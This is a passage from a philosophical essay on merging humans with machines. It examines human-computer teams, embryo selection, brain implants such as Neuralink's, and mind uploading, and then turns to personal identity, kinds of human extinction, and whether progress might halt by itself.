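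In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concluded that merging with machines is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer's main system, and then fade away. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He wrote that it might end with electrodes in the brain, or with everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

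Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that befriending a chatbot is not merging with it. The objection is fair, because friends can still want something that only one of them can have. Altman has kept the idea of merging but made it more gradual. In a later essay, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he writes that "the merge happens slowly". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* doubts that humans can keep their collective grasp on the world without a faster "fusion of man and machine".

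The argument has a gap, because joining some people to machines does not stop anyone from building machines with no person inside. By Vinge's own reasoning about competition, companies and armies would build them as soon as the human part made a system slower or more expensive. Merged people might also fight one another, since merging with computers does not give them the same interests. Merging protects people only if they can keep pace with pure machines, and the four proposed routes differ a good deal in how likely that is.

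### Human-computer teams

The easiest route is the mildest form of Vinge's intelligence amplification, a person working with a good computer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he guessed that someone with a PhD and a 1993 workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted software that took guidance from its user as well as giving information, and networks that made a group more effective than its members. He also proposed letting human-computer teams into chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wanted to know whether a person could use that power to get "something even better".

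In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, played Veselin Topalov in a match in León, Spain, in which both men could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament admitted any combination of people and machines, including grandmasters with strong computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse method. For years afterwards, writers on technology cited the result as evidence that people would always have something to add to what computers could do.

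But the engines kept improving. In 2005 a human partner could notice long-term plans that an engine failed to find, or decide which engine to trust when two disagreed. The best engines are now several hundred rating points stronger than the world champion, and a partner who overrules one is usually making a mistake. Human-computer play survives in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. The great majority of top correspondence games end in draws. A good partner might still add something too small to change the result, since perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw. But a contribution that small would not stop machines from replacing people.

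Evidence from beyond chess shows the same pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Teams did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

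In most of these experiments, people and AI attempted the same task, whereas real organisations divide the work. A person might still contribute by choosing the goals, even after the machine did everything else better. But the person would stay in charge only as long as the machine pursued those goals, so this arrangement requires the control over machines that merging was supposed to make unnecessary.

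### Biological enhancement

Biological methods change people more deeply, but slowly. One method is to create several embryos by IVF, estimate from their genes which would grow up to be the most intelligent, and implant that one. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points, and the best of a hundred about 19, if scientists could read the relevant genes well enough, which they could not at the time. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the genetic predictors that existed and estimated the gain from choosing among ten embryos at about 2.5 points.

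Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection. Scientists would turn cells from the chosen embryo into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from them, and select again, so that several generations would take only a few years in the laboratory. In theory, ten rounds could add more than 100 IQ points. Nobody has done this with humans, and IQ tests do not measure intelligence so far above that of the people who designed them. Raising intelligence through gene editing is difficult for a different reason, which is that intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV, was targeting a single gene.

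Even a perfect enhancement method would produce babies, who need about twenty-five years to become researchers, while AI companies release new models several times a year. Enhanced people might still help by finding better ways to control machines, but somebody would have to hold back superintelligence until they grew up. Transcendence by this route would therefore depend on a long period of partial stasis.

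### Brain implants

An implant could in principle improve an adult. The devices now in use record electrical activity in or near the brain, mostly in the region that controls movement. Software learns which patterns go with which intended movements and turns them into commands for a computer. Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. The human cortex, by comparison, has about 16 billion neurons. Musk's hopes go beyond medicine. Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE cover story about Neuralink's first patient, reports that Musk expects humans and machines to become one.

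Very few people have such an implant. NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy* put the worldwide total "only in the hundreds" in May 2026. Reuters reported that Neuralink had 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 trial participants by late January 2026. By November the company claimed more than 30, according to *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026), so it had added one or two people a month. US regulators had just let Neuralink begin a trial that could support an application to sell the device, which remains experimental.

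China has moved faster. In March 2026 its regulator approved an implant called NEO. *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) describes it as the first invasive implant for movement approved anywhere for use outside a trial. NEO sits on the membrane around the brain and uses eight sensors to control a robotic glove for people with spinal injuries. By November doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it. A scientist quoted in 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026) estimated that about 120 people in China had had a brain implant of some kind for more than a month.

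These devices restore lost abilities. Whether they could take anyone past the normal human level depends partly on how fast people can communicate. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, estimated in a paper first published in December 2024 that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in speech, video games and memory contests. The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits a second.

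The implants are now close to that limit. Able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10 bits a second on Neuralink's test, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). In October 2026 the company announced that one participant had reached 11.32, up from its earlier record of 10.39. Neuralink says this is better than most able-bodied people, but ETV Bharat (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked the comparison. CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) also warns against ranking laboratories' results, because they use different tasks and ways of counting.

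Text output is slower. Another Neuralink participant produced 75 words a minute through a speech implant, with 5.8% errors, or about 6 bits a second at one bit per character. Using an academic device described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, a paralysed person typed 22 words a minute, or about 2 bits a second, with 1.6% errors. This is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move or speak, but it does not suggest that a healthy person would get much from the operation. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second and might as well use a telephone.

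Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims a much higher transfer rate, over 200 bits a second, on a benchmark the company designed. The tests involved playing sounds to sheep and identifying the sounds from their brain activity. They show how much a device can read from a brain, but a faster connection would not make a person who decides things at 10 bits a second decide any faster.

People who expect more from implants can reply that the limit applies to deliberate action, and that a device extending thought itself would not have to send everything through speech or a cursor. Kurzweil expects roughly this when tiny robots link the brain to computers. No implant yet adds memory or reasoning in this way. Vinge thought a link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but that simply sticking a high-capacity grid into an adult brain "certainly won't do it". He suggested putting the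 connection into animal embryos so that the brain could develop around it, which in humans would bring back the twenty-five-year wait.

AI speeds up work on implants. Brain signals drift, so Neuralink's users had to recalibrate their devices for about ten minutes a day. The company cut this to ten minutes a week for some users by training software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings. But surgery and clinical trials remain slow, and progress in AI also improves the machines that implants are supposed to help people match.

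A recent Neuralink test shows where this may lead. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) describes a man who has lost movement and speech to ALS. He thinks "Hey Neuralink" and a request, and an AI agent carries it out on his computer. This restores much of his independence, but he is delegating the work, as other people do when they talk to an AI agent. He supplies only a few words, and a better agent would not make him any more necessary.

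### Uploading

Uploading would copy the structure of a brain into a computer and run the mind there, removing the slow biological part altogether. Chalmers thought that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core eventually. The next section discusses whether the result would be the same person.

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom set out the procedure in a 2008 roadmap. Technicians would preserve a brain and cut it into extremely thin slices, destroying it, then photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would follow every neuron from slice to slice and find the synapses where neurons connect, to reconstruct the whole network. Researchers would then give each neuron and synapse equations describing how it responds to signals. A computer would run those equations, connected to a robotic or simulated body that would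 supply sensory input and carry out movements.

Scientists have completed the first steps only for very small animals. In 2024 an international team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 another group mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together. With about 166,000 neurons, it was the largest complete nervous system mapped by then. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. Images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex filled 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain has more than a million times that volume, so images at the same resolution would fill over a billion terabytes.

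Faster microscopes and cheaper storage may solve the problem of size, but a wiring diagram may still not hold enough information. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, yet no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. Images of dead tissue do not directly show how strong a connection is, or how hormones and other chemicals change a neuron's behaviour.

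Simulations of the fly brain have worked better. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 fly neurons, using the wiring diagram and a simple rule for when a neuron fires. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the neurons that extend the mouthparts also became active, as they do in real flies. That is impressive for such a crude model, but the model could not learn, and an upload that could not form new memories would be a poor way to survive.

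Uploading is the only one of the four routes that could plausibly keep pace with AI. An upload could run on faster hardware and copy itself, and programmers could alter it. But it would start as a mind that evolution shaped for other purposes, and a mind designed for computers might use the same hardware better. To match such a mind, the upload might have to replace so much of itself that little of the original remained.

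To save humanity from superintelligent machines, uploading would also have to arrive before them. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that research on emulating brains might teach engineers enough to build brain-like AI before anyone could upload a person. If superintelligence came first and then developed uploading, people would get it only if the machines were already willing to provide it, so uploading would not be what saved humanity, even if it greatly benefited people.

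### Whether the change would be good

Bostrom made the best-known case for wanting to become posthuman, should one of these routes work, in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). He counts a being as posthuman if at least one of three general capacities goes far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. These are the capacities to stay healthy, to think, and to feel and respond emotionally. Most people already want another healthy year, a better memory and a deeper enjoyment of music or company, and Bostrom sees no reason why more of these things should stop being good just above the present human maximum. He claims only that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people could have reason to want one.

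Bostrom and Toby Ord had earlier proposed a test for people who disagree. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. If both changes would be bad, the present level must be about right. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had happened to put it there, so the critic has to explain what is special about that level.

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, accepts moderate enhancement but argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that radical enhancement would destroy much of what people have reason to value. People care about a marathon because they can imagine the runner's effort from their own experience. A being that covered the distance in five minutes would be a better runner, but few human spectators could relate to what it had done. On this view, friendships and life's work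 also matter to people on a human scale, and a radically enhanced person might outgrow them.

Bostrom can answer that a child has good reason to grow up, even though she cannot understand most adult pleasures and will lose interest in many of her own. The comparison has limits, because adults can tell a child what to expect. Agar's argument gives people who already have human attachments a reason not to change, but it does not show that a posthuman life would be bad for somebody born to it. And if the alternative is extinction, those attachments will disappear anyway.

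In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights depend on the belief that all people share a human essence beneath their differences. If some people made themselves superior, they might claim more rights than everyone else. *The New Atlantis* adds that enhancement would not stay voluntary for long, because once enhanced people set the standard, others would have to keep up or lose their prospects and even their recognition as members of society. Intelligent people already tend to marry each other, and enhancement could turn this tendency into something close to a genetic caste.

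Bostrom replied in 2005 that people already differ enormously in talent and still have equal rights, and that societies can give dignity to posthumans without taking it from humans. The philosopher Allen Buchanan supports him with the idea of a threshold. If people have rights because they can reason about how to act, someone who reasons ten times better is further above the threshold but has no more rights.

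This is a good answer about what posthumans would owe to humans, but Fukuyama also fears what they would do. Altman's reason for merging with machines makes that fear hard to dismiss. He thinks a large difference in power between two species leads to conflict, and if that is true of humans and machines, it is probably also true of unaltered humans and merged ones. A transhumanist could propose making enhancement available to everyone, but people who refused it would still be at risk.

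In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that children whose parents chose their genes could not see themselves as the sole authors of their own lives. A teenager can argue with her upbringing and reject it, but she can't do that with genes her parents chose. Transhumanists reply that nobody chooses their own genes, and that good health and a good memory help with almost any plan of life. Habermas thinks it matters whether the genes came from chance or from someone's intention. His objection has some force when parents want a musician, but much less when they want a child without a hereditary disease.

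His objection does not apply to an adult who chooses an implant or an upload, but it could if the adult had little real choice. *The Less Visible Side of Transhumanism Is Dangerously Un-radical* (Levin, 2024) describes a conflict between the freedom transhumanists promise and their other arguments. The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey, for instance, writes of a "duty" to conquer ageing. He and his colleagues have also suggested that using the technology might be morally required because it would cut healthcare costs and raise productivity.

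Levin mainly objects that nobody can know that an ageless life would be better. Doctors could not remove ageing and death without changing other things, because they lie behind people's wish to have children and their impulse to protect whatever is weak. Michael Hauskeller similarly argues in *Better Humans?* (2013) that improving someone's abilities is not the same as making a better human being, and that people value some things in life because they did not choose or make them. The New Atlantis applies this to a person's inner life, arguing that it grows out of struggling with limits and sometimes failing. On this view, somebody who could order a new body or mood like a car would gradually lose the sense of being anyone in particular.

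Levin supports her claim with Kant, who held that people can understand only what they could possibly experience. She goes too far when she places ageless beings outside that limit. A woman who stayed thirty for five hundred years would still live in space and time and could still meet other people. Her life is hard to imagine in detail, but it is not beyond possible experience, as God is. Levin's objection is more convincing against minds that differ from ours in every respect, and Bostrom himself has a fictional posthuman call its life "beyond words and imagination". The Philosophers' Magazine goes further and calls the future after the Singularity a "perfect blank", about which people cannot even estimate probabilities.

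Bostrom (2009) wrote in *The Future of Humanity* that people need realistic pictures of the future to make sound decisions. Levin also uses this remark against him, arguing that if people cannot form such a picture of posthuman life, they should not go ahead. But Bostrom added that needing such pictures does not mean people can have them, and that there is a lot of room between knowing exactly what will happen and having no idea. Levin accepts that nobody can show an ageless life would be worse.

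A transhumanist can avoid choosing the whole future at once by taking small steps and judging each by its results. People can cure one disease of old age after another without having to imagine life at five hundred. Levin objects that transhumanists slide from wanting a longer life to wanting the longest one possible, and The New Atlantis doubts that people could stop if every step offered more comfort and health. Small steps give people a chance to notice a mistake, but they take time, and anyone who wants to merge before superintelligence arrives may have to take each step before seeing the results of the last.

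## Whether a person or a species survives such a transformation

Transcendence is supposed to be the outcome in which humans survive. If uploading kills everyone who undergoes it and starts up computers that remember being them, it is much closer to extinction than its supporters hope. Humanity might still survive as a species, depending on what "humanity" means, even though the people who uploaded had died.

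### What makes someone the same person

A woman of eighty may have little in common with the child she was, but she is the same person. Her identical twin is far more like her than that child was, but is a different person. Likeness alone therefore can't settle whether a person survives an upload.

Psychological accounts of identity go back to John Locke, who imagined in 1694 that a prince's consciousness of his past life entered the body of a cobbler. Locke thought the resulting person would be the prince. People forget most of what happens to them, so later versions require only overlapping links. For example, a woman of eighty remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten. Lasting intentions and character traits also count as links. Kurzweil holds a view of this kind, and compares himself to the shape of a stream flowing around rocks, which persists while the water changes.

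On the biological account, a person is an organism and lasts as long as its life does. Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us was once a fetus with no memories or plans, and that any of us could end up in a vegetative state with none, so our survival can't depend on psychology. If he is right, nobody can survive by uploading, because a computer has no metabolism. The procedure could at most produce a machine that resembles the person.

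Buddhist philosophers and David Hume denied that there is a lasting self. Hume looked inward and found only perceptions, one after another. On this view, someone who knew everything that happened in an upload would have nothing left to find out about whether the same person survived. The question is like asking whether a club that folds and starts again years later, with the same name and rules, is the same club.

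### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Uploading* (2014), Chalmers distinguishes three kinds of uploading. Gradual uploading replaces a brain bit by bit, destructive uploading scans a brain and destroys it, and nondestructive uploading leaves the original alive.

In the gradual case, surgeons replace each neuron with a device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so the patient talks and acts as before. Chalmers concludes that the patient would stay conscious, because he finds both alternatives, sudden loss and gradual fading, hard to believe. If consciousness vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron out of billions would end a full inner life. If it faded, a patient halfway through, for whom bright red had dimmed to a dull pink, would sincerely report that the red was as bright as ever. That patient would be badly wrong about their own experience without any fault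 in their reasoning.

Searle had already described something like the case that Chalmers rules out. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagined a patient who goes blind as silicon chips replace his brain and hears his own voice say that he can see. But the chips do everything the neurons did, so it is unclear what part of the patient is left to think "I can't see".

A better objection comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. It ties consciousness to how the parts of a system physically affect one another, and implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, however accurate the simulation it runs. The theory is controversial, but its defenders already accept that a system can behave as if it were conscious without being so, so Chalmers's argument gives them little reason to change their minds. For them it would matter whether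 the surgeons used billions of separate devices wired like neurons or one computer that simulated them all.

Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a patient's brain each month for a hundred months. Suppose the patient stays conscious throughout. One month's change seems too small to end anyone's existence, and a person who survives every month survives all hundred. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that a particular month is fatal, or that for some months there is no fact about whether the original person still exists. Defenders of the biological account can readily say this, since an organism can survive getting an artificial hip but not being replaced by a computer with no living cells.

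The argument that a person survives gradual brain replacement does not require the process to take months. Surgeons who replaced 1% of the brain each second would finish in under two minutes, and at some speed gradual replacement is hard to tell from destroying one brain and building another. So either a person also survives a fast destructive upload, or the slow one is less safe than it looked. Chalmers finds these questions puzzling, but he is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival and would choose it over a scan.

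### Scanning the brain

The argument that a destructive brain scan kills the patient starts from a scan that leaves him unharmed. Chalmers calls the patient Dave and the upload DigiDave. After a nondestructive scan, DigiDave runs on a computer while Dave is still alive in his own body, so DigiDave is not Dave. Destroying Dave's brain a minute later wouldn't turn DigiDave into him, and it is hard to see how destroying it during the scan could do so.

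Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person survives as whichever later being most closely continues them, provided that it is close enough. On this view DigiDave, the upload made by scanning Dave's brain, is Dave if the scan destroys the brain and somebody else if it doesn't. This supports uploaders' hope of surviving, but it makes DigiDave's identity depend on the fate of a brain with which DigiDave has no further contact.

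Susan Schneider, a philosopher who works on machine minds, argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that scanning a person's brain would not move that person into a machine. She uses an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man with a fatal brain condition has himself scanned, expecting to wake up in a healthy android. He wakes up where he was, still ill, while the android goes off to live his life. Schneider argues that people, like other physical things, follow an unbroken path through space, and nothing that could be the man travels to the android. The same scan could also be used to start a thousand androids, and he couldn't be all of them. She also rejects the idea that the mind is a program, because a program is an abstract pattern, like an equation, and can't feel pain. In her view, only a particular thing that runs the program could be a person, and the man and the android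 are two separate things.

Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, concedes part of this but still thinks uploading may be worthwhile. He relies on the difference between a type and its tokens. *Emma* is one type, and each printed copy is a token of it. Uploading loses the token, which is the particular person, but saves the type. Whether that comforts a patient depends on what she wants. A composer who cares only that somebody finishes her symphony loses little, but a patient who is afraid of dying may take Walker's argument as confirmation that uploading would kill her.

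### Parfit's claim that identity is not what matters

Derek Parfit thought that whether the copy is the same person is the wrong question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons who transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies. Both patients wake up with the man's memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, most people would say that he had survived it. But he can't be both patients, since they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Strictly speaking, then, he no longer exists. Yet his relation to each patient is just what it would have been if the other transplant had failed, and a double success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, which a person can have with a future being without being identical to it.

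Parfit also held that psychological continuity could have any cause. He imagined a machine that destroys his body while recording every cell, then sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. He thought being replicated this way was about as good as ordinary survival. An upload is made of different material from the replica, but if it is conscious, Parfit's reasoning applies to it too.

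This is probably the best argument available to an uploader, but it relies on transplants that move living brain tissue, which a scan does not do. Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), bases people's concern for their own future on the continued working of the same brain. He can agree with Parfit that the man with two successful transplants has lost nothing important and still hold that scanning kills the person scanned.

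Parfit considered a harder version, in which a newer scanner leaves the traveller on Earth alive but damages his heart, so that he has a few days left. He talks to his replica on Mars, who promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit thought the traveller should regard the replica's survival as nearly as good as his own, though he knew how hard that was to believe.

In *Humanity's End*, Agar turned these doubts into a reason not to upload. He argued that if Searle is right about machines, an uploader dies, and if Searle is wrong, the uploader gains less than it seems, because future medicine could offer many of the same benefits to a biological body. For someone who gives uploading a one-in-ten chance of preserving them, it is a good bet only if the uploaded life would be worth more than ten times the biological life they give up.

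But the wager depends on having a decent biological life to give up. A patient with days to live risks very little by uploading, and if the trilemma is right, everyone is in a similar position. Uploading could then be a sensible last resort even for people who think it will probably kill them. Uploading many people would not spread the risk, though, because if computers can't be conscious, the procedure fails for everyone.

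### Vinge's dilemma about living forever

Vinge saw a difficulty that would remain even if uploading worked perfectly. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that a mind of fixed capacity cannot live forever, because within a few millennia it would resemble a "tape loop". He cited Larry Niven's 1967 story "The Ethics of Madness" as a chilling portrait of such a life. To live indefinitely, a mind would have to grow, but one that had grown enormously might look back and have no "fellow-feeling" for the person it started as, even though it would be everything that person was and vastly more. Vinge thought the idea of new forms of life growing out of old ones applied even to a single individual.

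Vinge worries that a mind of fixed capacity would eventually become a repeating tape loop, but this doesn't follow from arithmetic. Such a mind has a finite number of states and must eventually repeat one, but even 300 bits of memory allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The worry makes more sense if it is that the mind would run out of things that are new to it. Forgetting would help, since old pleasures would become new again, but someone who has forgotten their first thousand years is no closer to who they were then than someone who has outgrown those years.

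Bernard Williams had described a similar dilemma in 1973, using Karel Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, who has been forty-two for three hundred years and has stopped caring about anything. If her character stays fixed, everything that could happen to a woman like her has already happened. If it changes enough to keep her interested, her later life satisfies desires she doesn't have now, so she has less reason to want it. John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that many pleasures, such as music, food and friendship, can be repeated without going stale if they are spaced out. That seems right about boredom, and it makes the prospects for a mind of fixed size less hopeless than Vinge thought, but it doesn't solve the second problem, which a mind that keeps growing would still face.

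Parfit's distinction between connectedness and continuity is useful for a mind that changes gradually over a very long life. Two stages of a life are connected if direct links, such as a memory or an intention, last from one to the other, and continuous if a chain of such links joins them. Suppose that 95% of a person's direct links survive each decade. About 60% would remain after a century (0.95^10) and 0.6% after a thousand years (0.95^100). By then the person would still be continuous with their original self but barely connected to it.

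If psychological connectedness is part of what matters, as Parfit thought, immortality is an odd thing to want for oneself. An ageless woman could have good reason in every decade to want the next one, without having much reason today to want what her successor will enjoy in ten thousand years, because that successor would be more like a descendant. This does not affect the case for curing ageing, which depends only on the next few decades, but it weakens any promise that people now alive will be there for the rest of cosmic history.

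People change in the same way over an ordinary life, and nobody mourns a child who has become an adult. But growing up takes about twenty years. People who had to match rapidly improving machines would have to change much more in far less time, so the pressure to keep up, which makes transcendence necessary, would also make it less like survival.

Vinge expected superhuman minds to exchange thoughts over connections much faster than speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. There would then be no clear way to count the people present. He suggested that such beings might tell self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them, and he thought the era would be too different to fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate minds with slow links. His consolation was that knowledge, memory and thought "need never be lost".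 This is close to Walker's position, since Vinge's list of things worth keeping doesn't include any particular person.

### Kinds of extinction

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist who now criticises the movement, has sorted out the ways in which a species might disappear. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, describes three that bear on transcendence:

- terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever;
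- final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors;
- normative extinction, in which it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

In a comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres adds phyletic extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new posthuman species. This could happen without more deaths than usual. Parents with slightly altered genes could have slightly more altered children, until people were born who could not have had children with anyone alive today. As with Chalmers's hundred months, nobody could point to the step at which the change happened.

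In the standard AI disaster, a superintelligent machine kills everyone in order to make paperclips. In the terms above, this extinction is terminal but not final, because the machine is itself a successor. Someone who would have welcomed better successors would still consider it a complete disaster, because a universe of paperclips contains nothing worthwhile. Torres classifies this outcome as normative extinction.

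### Who counts as "humanity"

An existential risk threatens either extinction or the permanent loss of most of what the future could hold. Bostrom's 2013 definition, as given in *Extinction of the human species*, doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*. It covers anything that threatens to end "Earth-originating intelligent life" early or to permanently ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) likewise extends "humanity" to any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also count as human any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours.

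A person who wants to preserve the species and a person who hopes to see it superseded can therefore both sign a statement against human extinction. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, thus calls "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker says what "extinction" covers. Torres also claims that leading transhumanists are largely indifferent to what happens to *Homo sapiens* once posthumans exist. The definitions alone don't support that claim, because someone can think that a peaceful change of species would be no catastrophe and still be horrified by eight billion deaths. Usage also varies more than Torres suggests. *Human extinction*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, where many of these writers publish, defines the term as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*.

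Torres also said in an interview (Sirius, 2023, *TESCREALism*) that existential risk originally meant anything that might prevent a posthuman civilization. This is too narrow, because Bostrom's first definition, in a 2002 paper, also covered the annihilation of intelligent life. But that paper also counted a permanent failure to become posthuman as one kind of existential disaster, so the hope of transcendence was part of the concept from the beginning.

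In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns tests such definitions on imaginary cases. If a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, *Homo sapiens* would live on, but most people would feel that humanity was over, so the survival of the species is not enough. She thinks the survival of human abilities is not enough either. If everyone uploaded and the machines did science, enjoyed art and had more leisure than people ever had, she would still count it as extinction. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing.

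Her reason for including bodies comes from Williams, who distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. It matters to us that humans do these things, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Kinship is a good reason to leave out an artificial mind with no human past, but a weaker reason to leave out uploads. An upload might remember its first day at school and ask after its sister. The sister might well accept it as family, and it has some claim to be.

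Suppose everyone alive voluntarily uploads their mind through a scan that destroys the brain, leaving no biological humans. Whether humanity has survived depends on the definition used and on whether the uploads are conscious.

| What "humanity" means | If uploads are conscious | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Members of *Homo sapiens* (EA Forum) | Extinct | Extinct |
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Survives, and may flourish | Survives, but probably with its potential destroyed |
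| Moral agents, including new kinds (Ord) | Survives | Doubtful |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Extinct | Extinct |

In Torres's terms, replacing humanity with uploads is terminal extinction whether or not the uploads are conscious, and it is also normative extinction if they are not. Bostrom could call the outcome a success if the uploads are conscious and an existential catastrophe if they are not, even though the two worlds might look identical from outside.

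These definitions don't depend on whether the uploads are the same people who were scanned. If the uploads are conscious but Schneider is right about scanning, then eight billion people have died without expecting to, and eight billion new people who remember their lives have taken over their homes and jobs. Humanity has still survived by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. The trilemma has no separate category for an outcome in which humanity transcends but every human being dies, so anyone who offers transcendence as a way to survive needs to explain why it would not be this outcome.

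### Becoming something one cannot imagine

David Roden's *Posthuman Life* (2014) distinguishes posthumans from humans by whether they still belong to human society, rather than by what humans essentially are. Roden uses "human" broadly for the whole network of people, institutions, domestic animals and tools that depend on one another. He defines a posthuman as a being that has left this network because of a technical alteration and pursues its own ends outside it, or a descendant of such a being. He calls the break "disconnection".

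Roden's test of disconnection gives different results from Bostrom's test, which is based on how far a being's health, thought or emotion exceeds the human range. An upload who still has a mortgage and serves on a local council has not disconnected, however fast she thinks. A program of modest intelligence that escaped its owners and kept itself running might have disconnected. If everyone uploaded together and kept their laws, friendships and quarrels, possibly nobody would become posthuman in Roden's sense.

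Roden also argues that people can't work out in advance what disconnected beings would be like, because studying human minds doesn't reveal the limits of all possible minds. The only way to find out would be to make such beings or become them. Supporters and opponents of the posthuman are then both judging it without knowing what it would be like.

The philosopher L. A. Paul found the same problem in ordinary decisions. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks readers to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say life is wonderful, but that no human could understand why. The usual rule for rational choice is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A human can't supply those values, because only becoming a vampire would teach them what it is like. The change would also alter what they care about,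 so it is unclear whether their earlier or later preferences should count. Paul thinks having a first child is a choice of this kind.

Richard Pettigrew, who works on decision theory, replies that people can treat their future values as one more thing they are uncertain about, and estimate them from what happened to others. Prospective parents can ask billions of others, but the first people to consider uploading would have no one to ask. Later candidates could ask existing uploads, but the answers would not show whether those uploads were conscious. A conscious upload would say that it felt fine and remembered everything, and so would an unconscious one that reproduced the patient's behaviour. Because this testimony is equally likely in either case, it should not change a person's confidence that uploads are conscious, no matter how many of them give it.

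Paul's answer is that people can choose a new kind of life to discover what it is like. That might be a good enough reason for one adventurous person to upload, but not for everyone, because if uploads turn out not to be conscious, the people who stayed behind will be the only people left. Some people would have to remain biological as insurance, and live beside uploads and machines far more capable than they are.

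## Whether humanity could refuse, and what refusing would cost

For people who want neither to die out nor to become posthuman, the trilemma leaves only stasis. Technical development could stop unintentionally, because people lose the ability or desire to go further, or it could stop because they decide that it should.

### Progress that stops by itself

Gunther Stent, the Berkeley molecular biologist from whom Vinge took the idea of a golden age, thought progress would end because of its own success. In *The Coming of the Golden Age*, he attributed progress to "Faustian man", his name for people with a strong will to control the world around them. He thought hardship breeds this will because people without security need power over events to survive. As progress makes life secure, each generation passes on less of the will to its children. Stent expected progress to level off soon and leave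 a society of leisure and easy pleasure, which he compared to Polynesia and thought he could already see among the hippies of Berkeley.

He also thought the sciences were nearly finished, with few deep problems left in chemistry and biology. Physics had no natural end, but its experiments were becoming too expensive and its aims unclear. Mathematics could go on forever, though human brains might not be able to continue it.

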